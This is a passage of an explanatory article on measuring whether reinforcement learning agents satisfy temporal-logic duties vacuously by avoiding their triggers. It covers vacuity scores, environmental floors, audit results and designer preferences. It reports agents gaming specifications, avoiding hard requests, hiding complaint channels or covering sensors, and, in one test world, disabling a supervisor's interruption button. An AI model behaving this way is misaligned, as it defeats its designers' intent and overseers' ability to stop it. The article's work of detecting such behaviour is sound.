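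The robot picked something up in 69 runs and met its duty in 49 of them, or 71%. Neither of the earlier numbers measures how well it delivers.

Bacchiani left the 20 violations out of the score so that a policy wouldn't count as non-vacuous merely because it usually fails. But if the robot had lost a parcel in all 69 runs with a pick-up, the only satisfying runs would be the 931 without a pick-up, and the score would be 1. A score of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the trigger never occurred. If no run satisfies the formula, the score is undefined. A reviewer should ask for the three counts in the table as well as the score.

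The score distinguishes the two robots from the first section, which both had an estimated satisfaction probability of 0.95. It is 0 for the robot that picked up a parcel on every run, and 90/95, or about 0.95, for the robot that picked one up on only 10 of its 100 runs.

The score also depends on how long a run is. Suppose a robot picks up one parcel in a hundred, at random, and always delivers it. If each run covers a single parcel, its score is 0.99. If each run covers a shift with 500 parcels, it picks up at least one in almost every run, so its score falls below 0.01, although it still leaves 99% of the parcels on the dock. Before comparing two agents' scores, a reviewer should check that their runs are equally long and offer about as many chances for the trigger to occur. To find out how often the robot ignores a parcel, the reviewer also has to count the parcels left on the dock.

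### How many runs are enough

Bacchiani's test environments are small enough for researchers to calculate the score exactly. In larger ones, as Bacchiani notes, they would have to estimate it from a sample of runs, and a rare trigger can easily be missing from a sample.

Suppose the trigger doesn't occur in any of 300 runs. If its true rate were 1% of runs, the probability of missing it every time would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. For any higher rate it would be lower still. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the trigger occurs in at most about 1% of runs. More generally, the limit p for n runs without a trigger comes from

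(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a trigger | Upper limit on its rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% limit may still be too high. If a company's robots work 10,000 shifts a year, that limit would allow about 100 shifts with a pick-up, and the 300 recorded runs don't show what the robots would do with the parcels.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and took place in conditions like those in which the agent will work. In an environment without randomness, such as Bacchiani's version of FrozenLake, a policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation repeats the same run every time it starts from the same square, so three hundred such runs provide no more evidence than one. If the reviewer recorded all the runs on quiet days, the limit applies only to quiet days.

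Avoidance also makes it harder to measure how well the agent responds. In the example with 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the satisfaction probability is about 97% to 99%. Only 69 of those runs included a pick-up, so the interval for success after a pick-up is much wider, about 59% to 80%. An agent that never triggers the duty produces no data on its response, so the reviewer has to trigger the duty to measure it.

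### Starting the agent with the duty already owed

When two policies perform equally well but one has a higher vacuity score, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger, because the tests haven't shown how that policy behaves when the trigger occurs. Dokhanchi and colleagues similarly suggest looking for starting conditions under which the trigger always occurs.

The reviewer can skip the trigger altogether and start the run just after it. For the warehouse robot, the test could go as follows:

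1. Switch off learning, so that the robot doesn't improve during the test.
2. Place the robot in situations that a real pick-up could have produced, for instance next to the dock with a parcel in its gripper.
3. Set the automaton to "response owed".
4. Fix a deadline, let the robot run, and count the deliveries.

It is easy to forget to set the automaton. If the robot holds a parcel while the automaton is in "nothing owed", the robot may ignore the parcel even if it can deliver it. Without a deadline, a robot that just carries the parcel around could never fail the test.

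If the robot delivers the parcel in all of 100 independent starts, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate of at most about 3% for starts like these, again with 95% confidence. The test shows that the robot can carry out its duty to deliver once it holds a parcel, but not that it can pick one up, since the reviewer put the parcel in the gripper.

Success also doesn't explain why the robot didn't pick up parcels before. The reward may have made leaving them on the dock better than picking them up, or just as good, or there may have been no parcels.

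Failure on the test is just as hard to interpret. The robot may have avoided parcels because it delivered them badly, or it may deliver them badly because it avoided them from early on and never practised. If the developers kept copies of the policy from different stages of training, the reviewer can run the test on each of them. If the robot delivered well halfway through training and stopped picking up parcels afterwards, it stopped for some reason other than never having learned to deliver.

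The test is also useful when avoiding the trigger is desirable. A robot that always drives around chemical spills may never have washed, during training or after it, but someone may one day knock over a drum next to it. Starting the robot in the middle of a spill shows whether it would wash.

### Reading a high score

Researchers disagree about how much a high vacuity score should worry a reviewer. Beer and colleagues wrote that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, say only that they often do. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, point to studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. They also complain that checking some definitions takes so much computation that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.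 *Temporal antecedent failure* raises the same two concerns and proposes a check that extends the original idea of antecedent failure to temporal logic.

The strict view makes the most sense for chips. Designers build an acknowledgment circuit because they expect requests, so if a model contains no requests, somebody has probably made a mistake. A learning agent, however, often controls whether the trigger occurs, and may be right to prevent it.

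A robot could score 0.95 because it drives past waiting parcels, because parcels rarely arrive at its dock, or because it goes around nearly every spill. To tell the two warehouse robots apart, a reviewer has to know the lowest possible score on each dock. To judge the spill robot, the reviewer also has to know what its designer wanted.

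## Finding out whether the agent or the environment kept the trigger away

Suppose two warehouse robots both have a vacuity score of 0.95, meaning each had nothing to deliver on 95% of the shifts that satisfied the formula. One works at a busy dock, where a parcel arrives on 60% of shifts. The other works at a quiet dock, where a parcel arrives on 5% of shifts, and it picked up every one. Only the robot at the busy dock avoided parcels, but a reviewer can't tell this from the scores without knowing what other policies could have achieved at each dock.

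### The environmental floor

Bacchiani defines the environmental floor as the lowest vacuity score that any policy could reach in the environment while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. A policy's excess is its score minus the floor.

At the busy dock, no parcel arrives on 40% of shifts. Even a robot that picks up and delivers every parcel has nothing to deliver on those shifts, so the floor is 0.40 and the excess is

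0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

If the robot satisfied the formula on all 100 shifts, then no parcel came during 40 shifts, the robot left a parcel on the dock during 55, and it delivered one during 5. The floor at the quiet dock is 0.95, so the excess there is 0.

The floor also depends on the satisfaction probability that the reviewer demands. Take a third dock, where a parcel arrives on every shift but any robot's gripper loses 5% of the parcels it lifts. A robot that always picks up satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. To do better, it has to leave some parcels alone:

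| Required satisfaction probability | Largest share of parcels a robot can pick up | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 40% | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

A robot with a score of 0.95 at this dock has an excess of 0.95 if the reviewer requires 95% compliance, but only 0.14 if the reviewer requires 99%. The stricter requirement makes the environment seem responsible for the avoidance, although the requirement itself rules out picking up more parcels. A reviewer should therefore set the required compliance rate before looking at the scores, and report it with the floor.

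Estimating the floor from the agent's own logs is also a mistake. Suppose customers stop sending parcels to a dock because the robot leaves them there for days. The logs then show no new parcels, and a reviewer who takes that as given would find no excess. But the customers would have kept sending parcels if the robot had delivered them, so the model used to calculate the floor has to include how customers react to the robot's behavior.

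Programs that construct controllers automatically from formulas have a similar problem. The engineer supplies a guarantee for the controller and an assumption about its environment, and the controller has to meet the guarantee only if the assumption holds. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck write in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that such programs often produce strategies that actively prevent the assumption from holding. They therefore require the strategy to always leave the environment able to do what the engineer assumed it would keep doing. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a similar requirement, called "assumption preserving".

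A reviewer can check whether people can still make requests in every situation the agent brings about. A robot that locks the dock door fails this check, but one that ignores parcels passes because customers can still bring them, so the check doesn't replace the floor.

### Computing the floor

A computer can calculate the floor exactly for a small environment. Bacchiani uses shortcuts where the formula or the environment is simple enough, and otherwise uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values of many quantities at once under linear constraints.

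The quantities here are visit frequencies. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), each variable is the expected number of times the agent reaches a certain state and chooses a certain action there. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, except for the states where runs start and end. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies such constraints to pairs of environment and automaton states. To compute the floor, the pairs must also record whether the trigger has occurred, because the two-state automaton for the response formula does not.

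At the busy dock, the robot faces a waiting parcel on 60% of shifts. If it picks the parcel up on a fraction x of all shifts and leaves it on a fraction y, then x + y = 0.6. Every nonnegative x and y with that sum correspond to a policy that picks up a waiting parcel with probability x/0.6.

The vacuity score is one probability divided by another, and the policy affects both. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is wrong to optimise the two separately. Suppose the gripper at the busy dock also loses 5% of parcels. The lowest probability of a shift without a pick-up is 0.40, for a robot that always picks up, and the highest probability of satisfying the formula is 1, for a robot that never does. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.40, but no policy achieves that score. The robot that always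 picks up satisfies the formula with probability 0.97, so it scores 0.40/0.97, or about 0.41.

The way around this is to guess a value λ for the score and test whether any policy does at least as well. A policy's score is at most λ if

Pr(formula satisfied without a pick-up) − λ × Pr(formula satisfied) ≤ 0

Both probabilities are sums of visit frequencies, so the condition and the requirement that the satisfaction probability reach the threshold are both linear. The computer then narrows down λ by repeatedly halving the range. With a reliable gripper at the busy dock, λ = 0.5 is possible, 0.25 and 0.375 are not, and 0.4375 is. After ten tests the range is less than 0.001 wide and contains 0.40.

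In environments with too many states to list, Bacchiani suggests estimating the floor from samples. But a reviewer doesn't always need the exact value, because any sufficiently compliant policy puts an upper limit on the floor. If a person steering the robot by remote control complied often enough and had a vacuity score of 0.45, the floor is at most 0.45, and a robot that scores 0.95 has an excess of at least 0.50.

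### Comparing equally successful policies

The floor doesn't reflect how well a policy does its job. The policy with the lowest vacuity score might spend the whole shift fetching parcels and neglect everything else, and it would then be unfair to hold another robot to that standard.

Bacchiani therefore adds a comparison among trained policies that perform about equally well. Two policies match if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their average task rewards by at most 5% of the range of rewards. A policy's matched excess is its vacuity score minus the average score of the other policies that match it. Including the policy itself in the average would pull the result towards zero.

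If the robots matched to the one at the busy dock average 0.80, its matched excess is 0.15, even though its score is 0.55 above the floor. The other robots also leave many parcels, though fewer. If every robot in the comparison avoided parcels completely, each would have a matched excess of 0. The measure can show that one way of training produces more avoidance than another, but it can't detect avoidance that all the robots share.

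### How Bacchiani trained the agents

Bacchiani used these measures in an audit of agents trained in small simulated worlds. The main learning method was Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimates after every step. The agent chose a random action 30% of the time at the start of training and 2% at the end. Training stopped when the table matched the exact optimum, which a computer can calculate for worlds this small, or when the agent reached its episode limit.

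The audit compared three reward schemes:

- The task reward is the world's original reward and takes no account of the formula.
- The satisfaction reward comes at the end of a run, and only if the run satisfies the formula.
- Distance shaping adds a reward whenever the run gets closer to satisfying the formula, and deducts one whenever it moves away.

Over a complete run, the rewards that distance shaping adds and subtracts cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on where the run starts and whether it ends in success. Bacchiani uses this to prove that distance shaping and the satisfaction reward have the same best policies. If agents trained with them behave differently, the cause is how they learn, not which behaviour earns the most reward.

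### FrozenLake: same reward, different routes

The audit's main result comes from FrozenLake, the grid world with one route through "act" and "reset" and another that avoids "act". Since the first route satisfies the specification too, the floor is 0. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each reward scheme, each from a different random seed:

| Reward scheme | Mean matched excess | 95% confidence interval |
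|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reward | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task reward | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

With the satisfaction reward, 44 of the 50 agents had a positive excess.

These averages can be converted into counts of agents because a trained agent repeats the same run in this version of FrozenLake, so its vacuity score is 1 if it avoids "act" and 0 if it doesn't. If each satisfying agent has equal weight, the three averages correspond to 44 of 50 agents that avoided "act" with the satisfaction reward, 28 of 49 with the task reward, and 24 of 50 with distance shaping. The task reward total is 49 because one agent failed the specification and has no score. These reconstructed counts reproduce all three published averages to the third decimal.

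The negative figure for distance shaping is relative to the other schemes. Matched excesses within one group of policies always add up to zero, so if one scheme is well above average, the others combined must be below it. Distance shaping produced far less avoidance (48%) than the satisfaction reward (88%), but only slightly less than the task reward (57%). With about 50 agents each, that smaller gap could easily be chance.

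Early exploration is a likely reason for the high figure. With the satisfaction reward, an agent that wanders onto "act" earns nothing unless it also finds "reset" before the run ends, while an agent that misses "act" only has to reach the goal. Most early successes are therefore runs without "act". Once the agent has learned such a route, it gains nothing by switching to one that triggers the request and responds, so training can favour avoidance even when both routes earn the same reward.

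Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a related learning method. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular setting. But they all used the same small world, and none of the other worlds in the audit showed a difference of this kind. The audit is a preprint by a single author. It covers only agents that store their estimates in tables, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in agents that use neural networks.

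### Taxi, OfficeWorld and the other worlds

In Taxi, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. Bacchiani added the rule that after a maintenance warning, the taxi must eventually visit the maintenance location. Every trained agent, whatever its reward scheme, avoided the situation that sets off the warning, so none ever had to make the visit.

Bacchiani classifies this as "invariance", meaning that the environment, not the training, explains the avoidance, and advises engineers not to credit the learning method with it. The evidence is weaker than in FrozenLake, because the classification rests on the agents' uniform behaviour and the paper gives no floor for Taxi. If the 22 steps leave no time for a detour to the maintenance location, the floor is 1 and the environment forced the avoidance. If there is time, the floor is lower, and all three schemes led the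 agents to the same choice. Each scheme also had only five agents, so a scheme that produced a different kind of agent 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing none.

In OfficeWorld, the agent delivers coffee and mail and must stay out of decorated squares. The map has an equally good route around them, and every agent took it. The rule bans entering the squares and doesn't call for a response, so going around them is what it requires. But because every agent did so, a reviewer can't credit any reward scheme with teaching the agents to be careful.

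Another OfficeWorld test was about whether agents fetched the coffee or the mail first. Each order went unused by about half of the agents. Bacchiani found no clear difference between the reward schemes, so the choice seems to have been due to chance.

The rest of the audit used worlds that other researchers had published. In most of them, the reward scheme decided whether the agent satisfied the formula at all:

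| World and rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Water tank: after switching a valve, leave it in the new position for a while | Agents rewarded for the formula switched and complied almost always, with a vacuity score of 0 |
| Grid with a moving enemy: after coming near it, eventually get far away | 11 of 11 agents learned a satisfying policy with distance shaping, none of 11 with either other scheme |
| Grid with bombs: after a streak of contact, no contact at the next step | 28 of 28 with distance shaping, none of 28 with either other scheme |
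| Absent supervisor: no punishable action while the supervisor is away | Satisfaction probability of 1 with distance shaping, 0.5 with the other schemes |
| Interruption button: never disable the supervisor's ability to interrupt | 47 of 50 agents disabled it with the task reward, none with the other schemes |
| Whisky and gold: never drink the whisky, which makes later actions unreliable | 27 of 50 agents complied with certainty with the task reward, all 50 with each other scheme |

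Unlike in Taxi, the controller in the water tank can't avoid the trigger, because it has to switch the valve to do its job. In the two grids, most of the agents never learned to satisfy the formula, so for them there is no avoidance to explain.

### Why retraining without the clause often proves little

The natural way to test whether the response clause made the agent avoid the trigger is to weaken the clause until it requires nothing, train a new agent, and compare it with the original. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can fail.

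Every run that satisfies the full specification also satisfies the weakened one, so a policy that satisfies the full specification with certainty earns the highest possible reward under both. In FrozenLake, the weakened specification only requires the agent to reach the goal and stay out of the holes, and the route around "act" fully satisfies both specifications. If both agents learn that route, the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the clause had no influence. The agents may also learn different routes merely because each settled on one of several equally good options.

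Avoidance makes this problem more common. If an agent can do its task with certainty without ever triggering the duty, then some policy is perfect under both specifications.

The proof is a good reason to distrust a comparison between two single agents, or a finding of no difference. It is a weaker reason to doubt a difference that persists over many seeds. The satisfaction reward and distance shaping also have the same best policies as each other, yet Bacchiani attributes the gap between them in FrozenLake, measured over 50 seeds each, to the reward scheme.

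A more basic obstacle is that many weakened formulas are unusable. A weakened formula may be true of every run, or it may be identical to the one produced by weakening another part. Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications, in which 4,526 parts could be weakened. Only 631 of those parts, or 14%, passed an automatic check for such defects.

An experiment with two incompatible goals avoids the problem of shared solutions. Bacchiani trained 50 agents in FrozenLake to visit "act" on their way to the goal and 50 to reach it without visiting "act". All of them learned their task, and the statistical difference between the groups was far larger than chance would produce. This confirms that the method can detect an influence of the specification when there is one, but the test was an easy one because the two groups had opposite instructions.

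### When the agent avoids only the hard requests

An agent can also answer easy requests and avoid difficult ones. Suppose 1,000 parcels arrive at a warehouse over ten shifts:

| Parcels | Arrived | Picked up | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | 780 (97.5%) | 772 (99% of those picked up) |
| Heavy | 200 | 10 (5%) | 6 (60% of those picked up) |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79%) | 778 (98.5% of those picked up) |

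The robot picks up at least one parcel on every shift, so its vacuity score is 0 and there is no excess over the floor. Yet it raised its delivery rate by leaving heavy parcels on the dock. Its rate was 98.5%, but would have been 91% if it had accepted every parcel and delivered each type as reliably as it did.

Researchers have found a similar effect in image and text classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that declining generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups, which goes unnoticed unless someone checks each group's accuracy.

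The reviewer can fix this by counting triggers separately for each type of request, using a formula such as G(pick up heavy → F deliver heavy), and dividing each count by the number of opportunities. For heavy parcels, that gives 10 pick-ups in 200 opportunities, or 5%. If the robot had never encountered a heavy parcel, the rate would be undefined, and the reviewer couldn't conclude that the robot had avoided them.

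In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) had people fill simulated grocery orders of different sizes. They couldn't refuse an order, but they could postpone it and do an easier one first. Kagan measured how often they cherry-picked in this way, counting only decisions where they had the opportunity. People were more than twice as likely to pick an easy order out of turn just after a new order had arrived. An agent might likewise be selective only when it is busy, so a reviewer should compare busy and quiet periods as well as types of request.

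People who cherry-picked easy orders more often also made more errors, but the link disappeared when Kagan compared each person's decisions only with that person's other decisions. Apparently the same people tended to do both, and cherry-picking didn't cause the errors. Likewise, if robots that avoid heavy parcels also deliver badly, the avoidance may not be the cause.

Selective acceptance can also be the best policy for the task. *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (2024) studies a system that accepts or rejects incoming jobs of several classes. In the best policy, each class has its own limit, and the system accepts a job only if the number of jobs already inside is below that limit. If heavy parcels have a low limit and mostly arrive at rush hour, a robot that follows this policy will accept few of them. To distinguish it from a robot that never takes heavy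 parcels, the reviewer has to check whether the robot accepted the heavy parcels that arrived when it had little else to do.

### Judging a single run

Sometimes the dispute is about a single shift, where scores and rates don't help. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for an outcome. An agent is actively responsible if its choice made the outcome certain whatever the environment did. It is passively responsible if, given what the environment did, it could have prevented the outcome. In the paper's example, a robot that doesn't water a plant on a day without rain is passively responsible for the plant's death, because it could have watered the plant.

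A warehouse robot that is set to stay in a corner for the whole shift ensures that no pick-up occurs, so it is actively responsible for the missing trigger. Whether it is also passively responsible depends on whether a parcel came, which the log may not show. For such cases, De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome in at least one environment consistent with the log. This rule leans towards blaming the agent, since it can be held responsible because of missing information in the log.

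### Whether the agent gains by controlling the trigger

All of these comparisons start from what the agent did, whereas *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) starts from the reward and works out what an optimal agent would have an incentive to control. It represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and some nodes stand for the agent's decision and its reward.

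Their central concept is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable, such as whether a pick-up occurs, if changing its decision's effect on that variable, with all the decision's other effects held fixed, would change the expected reward under every optimal policy.

A robot that sometimes loses parcels and is rewarded only for satisfying the formula does best to leave them on the dock, so it has an incentive to control the trigger. If it never loses parcels, picking them up and leaving them bring the same reward, so it has no such incentive. If the robot sometimes loses parcels but is rewarded for each delivery, with a moderate penalty for losses, it again has an incentive to control the trigger, this time by picking parcels up. A reviewer who finds an incentive therefore also needs to calculate its direction.

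A quicker test needs only the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences breaks this chain.

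The diagram is most useful when there is no chain. If a conveyor belt loads parcels onto the robot regardless of what the robot does, no arrow leads from its decision to the trigger, so it can't have an incentive to control the trigger. Finding a chain tells the reviewer little, because a reward based on the response formula creates one for every trigger the agent can influence. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that limits such incentives, proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards in its model. Everitt and colleagues also note that diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is.

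Incentives also fail to explain some avoidance. In FrozenLake, the policy that visits "act" and "reset" is optimal under the satisfaction reward, and it would earn just as much if it missed "act". A control incentive, as defined, must exist under every optimal policy, so there is none on the trigger. Yet about 88% of the agents trained with that reward avoided the trigger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader definition of incentives because, under the narrow one, some of agents' influence on their own reward functions counts only as an accidental side effect of optimisation.

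A reviewer can test whether an agent avoids the trigger for its own sake or as a side effect by changing the agent's surroundings and watching how it behaves. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose guaranteeing an outcome to see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was a reason for that behaviour. They apply this to agents trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin in front of such an agent, it still ran to the far right, so getting the coin was not in itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

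If a robot takes a long way around a chemical spill, the reviewer can clean the floor so that the robot won't enter a spill whichever way it goes. If the robot now takes the short way, it had been avoiding the spill. If it still takes the long way, the detour may have had another purpose, such as passing a charging station, or it may be a habit from training that the robot doesn't adjust. Ward and colleagues prove that their test correctly identifies an agent's reasons if the agent adapts optimally to every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains from it. Trained agents may not meet these conditions exactly, but Ward and colleagues think the test can still reveal their intentions in practice.

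## What must be known about the designer's wishes

Suppose a hospital robot must follow the rule G(enter lab → F decontaminate): whenever it enters the laboratory, it must later pass through the decontamination room. The robot never enters the laboratory, although it could on every shift, and under other equally compliant policies it would. When a reviewer locks the laboratory, the robot changes its route, so it had been avoiding the laboratory on purpose. The reviewer now knows that the robot kept the trigger from occurring, but still can't tell whether it is gaming the rule.

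### One formula, two designers

Suppose two hospitals have the same layout and the same robot, with blood samples to collect from the laboratory and meals to carry to the wards. Both designers wrote the same formula, which requires the robot to decontaminate if it enters the laboratory, and both robots learned never to enter. The first designer wants the robot to collect the samples, so the avoidance is gaming and the samples stay where they are. The second wants it to carry the meals and stay out of the laboratory, and added decontamination in case it strays in, so the robot is doing what that designer hoped.

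The argument from this example has four steps:

1. Avoidance is gaming only if it defeats what the designer wanted from the formula.
2. The two hospitals have the same formula, the same environment and the same policy.
3. Any method of judging that uses only these three must therefore give both robots the same verdict.
4. The correct verdicts differ, so the method is wrong about one of the hospitals.

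More measurements of the same kind don't help. The vacuity score and the environmental floor depend only on the formula, the environment and the policy, so they have the same values at both hospitals.

A method could avoid the error by giving no verdict. It could also base its verdict on what most hospitals want, but it would then be wrong about a hospital that wants something different.

The usual model of an environment includes a reward, which is a further statement by the designer about what they want. If the first hospital rewarded the robot for samples and the second for meals, a judge could use that statement to tell the two hospitals apart. But the statement can be wrong too, like the penalty of 30 for lost parcels that ended deliveries.

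Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) consider ordinary temporal logic unable to distinguish how an agent behaves from how it should behave. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they develop a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its optimal policies guarantee. A numerical value for each run determines which policies are optimal, so the agent's obligations depend on such numbers. In an example with five possible runs, the agent ought to bring about an outcome B. If the value of one run rises from 7 to 10, it ought to bring about A instead, although its actions and their probabilities are unchanged.

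With the penalty of 30, the definition implies that the warehouse robot ought never to pick up a parcel. A designer who sees this may realise that the penalty is too high. The logic takes the numbers as given, so someone has to compare its conclusion with what the designer wants.

The same difficulty arises with programs that construct controllers from formulas. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) call a specification complete if every system that satisfies it is what the user intended. They add that nobody can define completeness formally, since it depends on the user's intent.

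### Three outcomes to rank

The main missing information is the designer's ranking of three outcomes: no request occurs, a request occurs and gets a response, or a request occurs and gets none. The formula is violated only by the third and doesn't rank the first two.

If ties are allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three outcomes. Only three of them put the unanswered trigger alone in last place:

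| Best | Second | Worst | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| no trigger | answered | unanswered | unwanted, such as entering a spill |
| answered | no trigger | unanswered | wanted, such as picking up a parcel |
| no trigger and answered tie | – | unanswered | left alone, or a matter of indifference |

The designer should compare the outcomes in the same circumstances, for instance with the same parcel waiting on the dock. Otherwise, a designer who prefers quiet days might seem to oppose pick-ups.

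A tie can mean either that the agent may influence the trigger as it likes or that it should leave the trigger alone. In FrozenLake, nobody cares whether the agent visits both "act" and "reset" or neither, so it may do either. The second meaning applies to a robot that must halt whenever someone presses its stop button. A shift without a press may be just as good as one with a press and a halt, yet the designer would object to a robot that keeps out of everyone's reach, and also to one that bumps into people until they press the button. To recognise a trigger that should be left alone, the reviewer has to ask about runs on which the agent prevented or provoked it, as well as runs on which it occurred or failed to occur without the agent's influence.

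Some designers hold none of the three rankings in the table. Suppose a rescue robot must get a worker out of a collapsed building whenever it begins a rescue. Its designer may consider a failed attempt no worse than no attempt, and perhaps better, since the attempt might show other rescuers where the worker is. The formula counts the failed attempt as a violation and doing nothing as compliance, so it misstates the designer's wishes even if no agent ever exploits it.

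### When the response can fail

If the agent might fail to respond, the reviewer has to know how much better or worse each of the three outcomes is, as well as their order.

Let a be the value of an answered trigger, n the value of no trigger and u the value of an unanswered one. An agent that responds successfully with probability p does better by triggering the duty if

p × a + (1 − p) × u > n, which means p > (n − u) / (a − u)

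The fraction on the right is the success rate at which the designer starts to want the trigger. Three designers of warehouse robots could agree completely on the ranking and still differ on this rate:

| Cargo | Delivered | Left on the dock | Lost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcels | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Fragile goods | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Irreplaceable documents | 1 | 0 | −99 | 99% |

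If a robot that delivers 95% of what it picks up leaves everything on the dock, it goes against the wishes of the first two designers, but the third would rather it left the documents there.

The same calculation applies to the robot that avoids heavy parcels and delivers only 60% of those it takes. The designer with fragile goods would want it to keep avoiding them, but the designer with ordinary parcels would want it to take them too.

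The designer doesn't need to put numbers on the outcomes. The reviewer can ask how often the robot must succeed before the designer would rather have it try, and should compare the answer with the success rate a well-trained robot could achieve. A robot that delivers one parcel in five because it stopped practising early would fall short of all three rates, so using its current success rate would let its lack of practice excuse its avoidance.

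With an unwanted trigger, no success rate is high enough, because even a certain response is worse than no trigger. Strength of preference still matters if avoidance has a cost. Suppose a designer considers entering a spill and washing as bad as losing 10 minutes, and entering without washing as bad as losing 200. If washing always works, a detour around the spill is worth at most 10 minutes. If it fails 5% of the time, the detour is worth up to

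0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 minutes

A robot that stays at its charging station all day to be safe from spills pays far more than that.

### How the agent prevents the trigger

Even a clear preference for no trigger doesn't justify every way of preventing it. Suppose an online shop's software agent must reply to each complaint, and the shop would rather have no complaints. The agent could prevent them by checking orders before they leave the warehouse, or by hiding the complaint form. Both lead to "no trigger", the outcome the shop ranked first, but the shop wants only the order checks.

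A complaint matters to the shop mainly because it shows that a customer has a problem. If the agent hides the complaint form, the customer still has the problem but the shop doesn't find out. The designer's ranking therefore has to distinguish a customer who has no problem from one who has a problem and can't report it. The shop would rather receive a complaint and reply to it than have a customer who can't report a problem.

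Robots can take similar shortcuts. If a floor sensor determines whether the statement "the robot is in the spill" is true, a robot can keep the statement false by covering the sensor. It can also avoid spills by blocking a corridor that people need.

Some methods of causing a trigger are unacceptable even when the designer wants it to occur. A designer who wants more pick-ups, for example, doesn't want the robot to take parcels from the neighbour's dock. Designers can't list every acceptable and unacceptable method in advance, but they can say what the trigger stands for, whose choices the agent must not restrict and what it must not damage. A reviewer can then apply these criteria to methods nobody foresaw.

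### Conditional obligations

Logicians have analysed sentences of the form "B is obligatory, given A" since the 1960s. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) surveys Bengt Hansson and David Lewis's approach, which ranks possible situations from better to worse. In this approach, "B is obligatory, given A" is true if B holds in all the best situations where A holds. Logicians still use this definition, for example in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026).

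For the warehouse robot, "delivery is obligatory, given a pick-up" means that a pick-up with delivery is better than a pick-up without delivery. Situations without a pick-up don't enter the comparison, so the sentence leaves open whether the robot should pick anything up. It is true under five of the 13 rankings, including all three in the table. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) defines conditional obligation in the same way, by comparing "A and B" with "A and not B", and notes that this doesn't make A or B obligatory.

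An agent's unconditional obligations depend on which situations rank best overall. If none of the best situations contains the trigger, the agent ought to prevent the trigger. If all of them contain the trigger followed by the response, the agent ought to bring the trigger about. If the best situations include some with no trigger and some with an answered trigger, the agent has neither obligation. A single ranking therefore determines how the agent should treat both the trigger and the response, but a designer who states only the conditional obligation has revealed only part of that ranking.

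Sometimes a designer can't rank two outcomes. Parent distinguishes this from a tie. If two outcomes tie, a small extra benefit on one side decides between them. A designer who still hesitates even with that benefit probably finds the outcomes incomparable. A reviewer who recorded this as a tie would wrongly conclude that the designer doesn't mind avoidance.

The agent's obligations also depend on how "best" is defined. One definition requires a best situation to be at least as good as every other. If an answered trigger and no trigger are incomparable, neither meets this condition, so there are no best situations. Everything is then vacuously true in all of them, and the agent would be obliged both to cause the trigger and to prevent it. Another definition requires only that nothing be strictly better. Both outcomes then count as best, and neither obligation follows.

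Conditional obligations also allow for special cases, but the response formula does not. G(pick up → F deliver) implies that if the robot picks up a leaking parcel, it must deliver it. In the Hansson-Lewis approach, "delivery is obligatory, given a pick-up" doesn't imply that delivery is obligatory given the pick-up of a leaking parcel. The best pick-ups may all involve intact parcels, and the best thing to do with a leaking one may be to put it in a safe container. A robot that does so violates the formula but acts as its designer would wish.

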